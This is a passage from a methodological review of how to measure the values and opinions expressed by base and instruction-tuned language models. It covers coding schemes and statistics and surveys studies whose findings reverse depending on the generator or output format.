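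False positives distort the counts of rare values most, as they do the counts of rare political documents in training data. Suppose hedonism occurs in 2 percent of the human passages and 0.5 percent of the instruction-tuned ones. The coder from the example would report 6.3 and 5.5 percent, almost erasing the fourfold difference.

### Whose view a passage expresses

A passage can express a value without endorsing it, so it helps to record who expresses the value (the author or narrator, a character, or a quoted speaker) separately from whether the passage as a whole endorses it. In a base model's continuation of a novel, a grandmother may declare that a girl who leaves the village is no longer family, while the narrator portrays the grandmother as cruel. In a continued news report, a bishop may defend church weddings while the reporter takes no side. A coder that only looks for tradition will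 find it in both passages, although neither endorses it.

Human novels and news reports need the same treatment, but a human text usually has one author whose view a coder can try to infer. A base model has no such author, so one continuation of a column may read as if a priest wrote it, and another continuation of the same opening as if a trade unionist did. The average of their coded values describes the distribution of texts, and calling it the model's opinion would be misleading.

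Post-training may replace these many implied authors with one. Grief-Albert and colleagues discuss the theory that it steers a model towards a single assistant character, so that a model asked to answer as a Republican produces an assistant's imitation of a Republican. They add that their results could also have a simpler explanation, which is a general loss of randomness.

An assistant's text is difficult to code for a different reason. It can discuss a value without endorsing it. For example, an assistant asked whether families should keep up religious holidays may say that many people find comfort in tradition and that others prefer to create their own customs. Suppose 40 percent of human columns mention tradition and 30 percent endorse it, while 50 percent of an assistant's answers mention it and only 8 percent endorse it. Coding for mentions would make the assistant look more traditional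 than the columnists, but coding for endorsement would make it look much less traditional.

Disclaimers cause a smaller problem. If an answer says that an AI has no personal opinions and then recommends going to church, the coder should code the recommendation and record the disclaimer separately. Refusals, neutral surveys and passages with no relevant values also need separate codes, because a yes-or-no scheme may code all three as zero. Bhatia and colleagues treat neutral as a separate class from support and opposition.

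| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Endorses | A column argues that children should learn their grandparents' language |
| Rejects | A story shows an arranged marriage as a prison |
| Neutral | An answer sets out the case for and against church weddings |
| Refuses | An assistant declines to continue a sermon |
| No relevant value | A text describes how to repair a bicycle |
| Unreadable | A continuation repeats one sentence forty times |

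The last code matters mostly for base models. When Grief-Albert and colleagues had a model sort free-text survey answers into the survey's options, it could not place 13 to 21 percent of the base models' answers. One of the researchers checked 200 of its decisions and agreed with 74 percent of them. Nearly half of the disagreements were about whether an answer was usable at all, so the number of unreadable texts is uncertain.

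### Carrying out and reporting the coding

Coders should not know which source produced a passage, because someone who expects assistants to be bland may code their text as neutral. The source is hard to hide from coders who often use language models for writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five such people recognised 92.7 percent of AI-generated articles and mistook only 3.3 percent of human ones for machine text. People who rarely used language models for writing did little better than chance.

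*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) lists Markdown formatting and a lack of specific names, places and dates among the signs of machine text. Researchers can remove the formatting from all texts, but adding or removing details would change the content. They can also ask coders to guess the source of each passage after coding it. If coders systematically coded human passages differently when they mistook them for machine text, their expectations may have influenced the results.

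A language model may also treat its own writing differently. In Wu and Piper's data, GPT-4o gave 43 percent more labels to its own morals than to Gemini's, while Gemini gave only 3 percent more labels to GPT-4o's morals than to its own. This could reflect a stricter threshold for assigning labels rather than a model's recognition of its own style. A coder from a model family that produced none of the texts is still safer.

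To estimate the error rates, at least two people should hand-code each passage in a random sample from each source. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) notes that even trained annotators agree only moderately on values in text. The correction therefore brings the machine's results into line with the judgement of these particular coders, who may be wrong.

The sample has to be random because including too many difficult cases distorts the estimate of accuracy. Crayton's scorer had an F1 score of 0.67 on a sample with many difficult cases and 0.92 on a balanced one. The sample also has to include every source. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports error rates for a model that judged whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar, but the test sample contained no pairs in which people had written both comments. The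 researchers assumed the same rates applied to those pairs and acknowledge that this is untested.

A report should give the share of passages with each code as well as any average, because an average can hide divisions within a corpus. Reporting how many different values appear in equal-sized samples is also useful, because an assistant could match the human rate for each common value but never express the rare ones.

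The uncertainty estimate has to account for how passages from the same source text are related. Wu and Piper have 588 human morals but only 14 stories. For the crime story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals contained the word "justice". If the codes for morals of the same story had a correlation of just 0.1, the 588 human morals would be equivalent to about 115 independent ones.

A bootstrap can account for uncertainty from both the choice of texts and the coder's errors. The researcher draws source texts at random with replacement until she has as many as in the original study. With each text, she includes its human remainder and all the base-model and instruction-tuned continuations of its opening. She also redraws the hand-coded samples, recalculates each source's error rates and corrected shares, and records the differences between sources. She repeats this procedure a few thousand times and takes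 the middle 95 percent of the recorded differences as the interval.

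## Findings that reverse when the generator changes

Post-training a base model can change whose opinions it expresses. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues showed this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) using OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups in the US population.

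The models wrote no text. For each question, the researchers read off the probability that a model gave to each answer letter and compared this distribution with a group's answers. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the ordered options, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a tenth of the answers from "a great deal" to the next option adds 0.1, and moving them two options along adds 0.2. If $W$ is this distance and $N$ the number of options, the alignment score for a question is

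$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

so identical distributions score 1. The table gives average scores for two OpenAI models.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Davinci came closest to moderates and people with low incomes, while text-davinci-003 came closest to liberals and people with high incomes. This doesn't show that post-training moves a model towards liberals, because text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals, the group for which the score fell least.

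The main reason is that text-davinci-003 typically assigned more than 99 percent of the probability to a single option. For example, it assigned nearly all of the probability to approving of Joe Biden, and no real group is that unanimous. On contentious topics, its answers resembled those that liberals and moderates would give if everyone in each group held the group's most common view.

The post-trained model from AI21 Labs behaved much like the base models, with scores of 0.813 for the lowest income group and 0.790 for the highest. Post-training therefore does not necessarily cause the shift towards affluent liberals found in OpenAI's models.

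*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) raises doubts about what such scores mean. It found that models' survey answers depended mainly on the order of the options. After this effect was corrected, the models spread their probability fairly evenly across the options, whatever the question. Such a model will score best with whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions.

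For example, a model that gives each of four options 25 percent has an alignment of 0.95 with a group that splits 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent, but only 0.73 with a group that splits 60, 20, 10 and 10, though it has no information about either group. In the economic survey that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, an even split is closer to the answers of very conservative people (a Wasserstein distance of 0.50) than to those of very liberal people (0.77), so a model that chose answer letters at random would look conservative.

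Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in a different order, but this doesn't answer the criticism if the answers are spread evenly across the options. The criticism applies less to text-davinci-003, whose answers were far from even. The evidence that it collapsed onto single answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that base models share the views of moderates with low incomes.

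### Political tests and incoherent answers

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 instruction-tuned models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Most of the tests placed the instruction-tuned models left of centre and the base models close to the centre. Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive because these models often failed to answer coherently. Their scores were also mostly indistinguishable from those of random answers, so the comparison is not clear evidence that post-training creates the political lean.

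The base models gave invalid answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the instruction-tuned ones. Even the valid answers were hard to interpret. GPT-3.5-turbo matched each response to one of the test's options, and Rozado checked a sample by hand. He agreed with its matches for 93 percent of the instruction-tuned models' responses but only 56 percent of the base models'.

A score near the centre is also ambiguous. Someone who wants moderate taxes and moderate public spending will get one, and so will someone who wants to abolish income tax and nationalise the banks. Rozado thinks the base models' scores came from contradictory answers that cancelled out.

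In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) added three measures based on the models' prose. He compared their vocabulary with phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, and used GPT-4o-mini to classify their policy recommendations and to rate how positively they wrote about 290 public figures. On all three measures, the base models leaned slightly left and the instruction-tuned models leaned further left. On the political tests, the base models again scored near the centre, so their apparent neutrality depended on the method.

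The size of the base models' lean remains uncertain because incoherent text reduces the measured value. If half of a base model's texts were too garbled to classify and counted as neutral, a 20-point lean in the readable half would appear as 10 points overall. Rozado suggests that the vocabulary measure's typical Democratic phrases, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday language than its Republican ones, such as "fiscal year". If so, ordinary prose would look slightly Democratic on this measure whatever its content.

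In Ceron and colleagues' later work on Olmo 3, stances changed in strength but not in direction after pretraining, which also suggests that post-training can amplify an existing lean. The 2024 results are still a useful description of what instruction-tuned models answered, but they cannot show which stage of training produced the lean.

### Writing essays with GPT-3 and InstructGPT

The choice of generator can also affect what people write. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. Each writer completed sessions of three essays, one without help, one with suggestions from davinci and one with suggestions from text-davinci-003 (which the researchers call InstructGPT). When a writer pressed a key, the model offered five ways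 to continue.

With either model, the writers accepted a suggestion about 70 percent of the times they requested one, and the model contributed about a third of the text. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo summarise every essay as a list of key points and measured how much the key points overlapped.

| Measure | No model | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
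| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Only text-davinci-003 made the essays significantly more alike. The effect came mainly from the text the model supplied, and the parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

This reversal is weaker than a change of sign. Davinci increased similarity about a third as much as text-davinci-003 did, and all its results lie between that model's and those for unaided writing. With only 100 essays per condition, the study could easily have missed a small effect of the base model. Text-davinci-003 is also much newer than davinci, so feedback training may not account for the whole difference. But later comparisons of matched pairs, such as Peeperkorn and colleagues' work on stories, support the view that post-training reduces variety.

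### Simulating people and estimating percentages

Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that studies of simulated opinion disagree partly because they test two different tasks. In what they call emulation, a model answers as one person after another, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model directly states what percentage of people would choose each option. Their study, published in August 2026, compares three matched pairs of models on both tasks, using 59 four-option Pew questions about economic issues.

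The researchers ran every test for the general public and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes. For emulation, each model generated 100 free-text answers per question, and another language model assigned them to the survey's options. The researchers chose free text because answer letters had proved unreliable. When they used letters, Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter base model did about as badly as an even split among the options.

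The table shows the Wasserstein distance from the real survey, averaged over the seven conditions, so lower is better. Spreading answers evenly across the options gives a distance of 0.582.

| Pair | Emulation: base | Emulation: instruction-tuned | Estimation: base | Estimation: instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
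| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

For the largest pair, the base model was clearly better at emulation and the instruction-tuned model clearly better at estimation, so which model looked better depended on the task. At emulation, two of the three instruction-tuned models matched the survey less closely than simply assuming that opinion was evenly divided on every question would have.

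The base models' advantage in emulation holds for all three pairs in all seven conditions. Their success against the even split is less convincing because it depends on the distance measure. By Wasserstein distance, which gives partial credit for an answer next to the right one, base models beat the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons. By total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares and ignores the order of the options, they beat it in only 11.

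The advantage of instruction-tuned models in estimation is less consistent. The two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models had nearly the same average error, but the instruction-tuned version had a much smaller error for the general public (0.351 against 0.529) and a much larger one for very conservative people (0.760 against 0.582). Which generator looks better can therefore depend on the group, even when the model family, task and questions are the same.

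#### Differences between groups

The researchers also compared how far apart each pair of groups was in the simulated answers and in the real ones. On average, base models shrank these distances to about 70 percent of their real size, and instruction-tuned models roughly doubled them. If two groups of people differed by 20 points, the base models would typically show a difference of 14 and the instruction-tuned models one of 40. A study of polarisation could therefore conclude that models make Americans look more united than they are, or more divided, depending on which type of model it used.

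The base models may have shrunk the differences even more, because small samples create differences by chance. Each group had about 80 usable answers per question. If a base model's answers followed the same uniform distribution for two groups, samples of that size would still have a total variation distance of about 11 points on average.

The prompts may also have contributed to the contrast. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had just said, for instance, "I am a Democrat." The instruction-tuned models were asked for the response that a person with that attribute would give, which might encourage a typical answer. But the base models also did better for the general public, where the instruction-tuned models were asked for the full range of American opinion. Giving both kinds of model the same interview would show how much the wording matters.

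Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest estimation error in the study, at 0.267, but the researchers could not make a matched comparison without its base model. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* reports that base models have kept getting better at matching human behaviour, but that post-training reduces this match more in newer models. On that evidence, there is no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models get better.

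### What a model answers and what it reports

Changing the output format can reverse a finding even when the model stays the same. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (*Speak vs. Know*, 2026) tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3.1 on questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each model to answer as a typical member of a country's population and recorded the probabilities of the answer letters. They also asked it to state the percentages for that population.

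For about 37 percent of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model was most likely to choose. For example, a model's stated percentages might put "very important" as a country's most common answer about religion, at 45 percent, but the model might still choose "rather important" almost every time when asked to answer as someone from that country.

The stated percentages were closer to the real survey, with average alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the answer probabilities. The improvement came from how evenly answers were spread across the options. On a scale where 0 means one option gets everything and 1 means an even split, real populations averaged 0.77, stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and answer probabilities 0.17 to 0.51. The two methods did about equally well at identifying the most common answer or one near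 it.

Some disagreements are probably trivial. If a model gives 34 percent for one option and 33 percent for another, a small change could reverse their order. The study would be more informative if it separated near ties from cases in which the model confidently chose an answer it had reported as rare.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu propose blending the two distributions, using a weight they fit to data. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, blending raised agreement with the model's most likely answer from 71.6 to 95.6 percent, but it also raised the total variation distance from human opinion from 28.8 to 33.8 percent. The blend may be a useful compromise for prediction, but a researcher who wants to know what values a model expresses should keep the two distributions separate, because users never receive text drawn from the blend.

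### Predicting choices in games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 matched pairs on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value over time. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides 20 times whether to trust a seller's description of a product. The negotiation game is about the price of a single item. The researchers also used two matrix games, in which both players choose between two actions and their payoffs depend on the combination. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect.

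The models predicted the moves without playing. Each received the rules and the history of the game so far, and the researchers recorded the probabilities of words such as "accept" and "reject". They calculated how strongly these probabilities correlated with people's decisions and noted which model in each pair did better. They left out pairs in which either model gave the decision words too little probability, or in which neither model predicted people even moderately well.

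| Setting | Pairs with base ahead | Pairs with instruction-tuned ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models did better than instruction-tuned models in 213 of the 235 comparisons on games with several rounds. The instruction-tuned models did better when people played a matrix game only once or chose between two lotteries.

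The number of wins does not measure their size. The typical advantage in correlation was between 0.04 and 0.11 in the repeated matrix games, depending on model size, and between 0.22 and 0.36 in bargaining. The comparisons are also not independent, since many of the pairs come from the same developers and all of them were tested on the same decisions.

Prompt format does not explain the result. The main comparison used plain text for base models and a chat template for instruction-tuned ones, but base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the template.

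The advantage also reversed within the games. In the first round, before there was any history, instruction-tuned models led 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though the last two leads could be due to chance. From the second round on, base models led 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 in the same three games.

Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what people approve of from what they do. Raters reward cooperative, fair and sensible behaviour, so post-training makes a model predict it. People may behave roughly as a textbook recommends in a simple game played once, but over many rounds they bluff, retaliate and respond to how the other player has treated them.

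To test the first part of this explanation, the researchers calculated the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, compared with averages of 0.41 for the instruction-tuned models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'. The instruction-tuned models' predictions were therefore closer to textbook behaviour, although these models may also have done well because training data contains many discussions of such games.

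The base models' success in long games could also have a simpler explanation. Next-token training gives a model a lot of practice at continuing patterns, and a buyer who has declined three times may well decline again. Comparing the base models with a rule that repeats the buyer's last decision would show how much of their advantage requires an understanding of reputation or revenge.

The human players played against language models or strategies derived from one, although they did not know this for certain. The study's results may therefore not carry over completely to games between people, but they do show that neither kind of model predicts human behaviour better in general.

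### An assistant playing roles, or less randomness

Grief-Albert and colleagues discuss two explanations for why simulated people vary too little. A single assistant character may be behind every role, or the model's output may have become less random in general. These explanations are hard to tell apart.

A loss of randomness can exaggerate differences between groups without any stereotyping, so exaggerated differences may not come from an assistant character, even when they look like stereotypes. Suppose that post-training sharpens a base model's answer shares as a low temperature sharpens token probabilities, by raising each share to a power $a$ greater than 1 and rescaling. If 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans support a policy, a base model that shrinks the difference to 70 percent of its real size will give 57 and 43 percent. With $a = 3$, these become 70 and 30 percent,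 a difference of 40 points, which is twice the real one.

The same calculation suggests a way to tell the explanations apart. If 80 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans support a policy, the base model will give 77 and 63 percent. Sharpening turns these into 97 and 83 percent. The difference stays at 14 points, below the real 20, so sharpening does not exaggerate it here. An assistant that caricatures Republicans might instead have most of them oppose the policy. Researchers could separate questions on which both groups have the same clear majority view from questions on which their majorities disagree. If instruction-tuned models exaggerate the differences on both kinds of question, a loss of randomness is not enough to explain the exaggeration.

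Uneven results across questions do not settle the matter, because sharpening could cause them. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) gave models the profiles of individual World Values Survey respondents. GPT-4o's answers to one question did not vary at all, although people's did, and its answers to another varied slightly more than people's. Sharpening would lead the model to give the same answer for all profiles that share a most likely answer, and would move answers further apart for profiles whose most likely answers differ.

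A loss of randomness alone is a weaker explanation for the game results. Sharpening makes a prediction of "accept" or "reject" more extreme, but leaves the decisions in the same order from least to most likely. This can change a correlation somewhat, but it could hardly make models better at predicting one-shot games and much worse at predicting repeated ones. Post-training must also change which behaviour a model predicts. That change does not require an assistant character either, because rewarding approved behaviour would have the same effect.

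Evidence on chat templates is mixed. Yun and colleagues found that removing the template roughly doubled the diversity of one model's stories, which fits the idea that the template makes the model write as the assistant. But in the games, instruction-tuned models still lost clearly when given plain text.

A more direct test would be to sharpen the base model's answer shares until they were as concentrated as the instruction-tuned model's, and then compare the two option by option. The researcher would have to sharpen the shares of the coded answers, because lowering the sampling temperature acts on individual tokens and can change which answers are common. If the sharpened shares matched the instruction-tuned model's for every group, there would be no need to assume that an assistant character affected the answers. If the instruction-tuned model's simulated Democrats, Republicans and Protestants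 all erred towards the answer it gives as itself, the assistant character would be the more likely cause.

The character-based explanation is still too imprecise for such results to count against it. It could predict that simulated groups will become caricatures, and so move further apart, or that they will all come to resemble the assistant, and so move closer together. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest checking whether answers for different groups pass through shared internal representations, and testing the model after each stage of post-training to find where the variety disappears.

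### A short test for published claims

Four questions help in judging any claim about what "language models" think, value or predict:

1. Which generator produced the output? The answer should include the exact model, whether it is a base or instruction-tuned version, and the sampling settings.
2. What did the prompt ask for: a continuation, an answer, an impersonation or a list of percentages?
3. Which research question can that output answer?
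4. Would the other kind of generator, or another form of output, change the sign of the result?

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared models with people in 66 countries and regions and found surprisingly high alignment with people in Mongolia. They suggested that the models might have picked up indirect signals about Mongolian society from regional media.

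All the models were instruction-tuned, and the prompt asked them to state percentages for 144 questions from the World Values Survey. The results therefore do not show what an assistant would tell a user who asked for its opinion.

*Speak vs. Know*, a later paper by the same researchers, partly answers the last question. OLMo 3.1's stated percentages ranked Mongolia second of the 66, but Mongolia fell to tenth when the researchers blended in the probabilities of the model's actual answers. They attribute its high rank to Mongolian opinion being almost evenly divided on many questions, so any flat set of percentages will resemble it. Neither study tested a base model. One that spread its probability evenly over the answer letters would probably put Mongolia near the top again, for the same uninformative reason. A ranking like this should therefore always include an even split as a reference.
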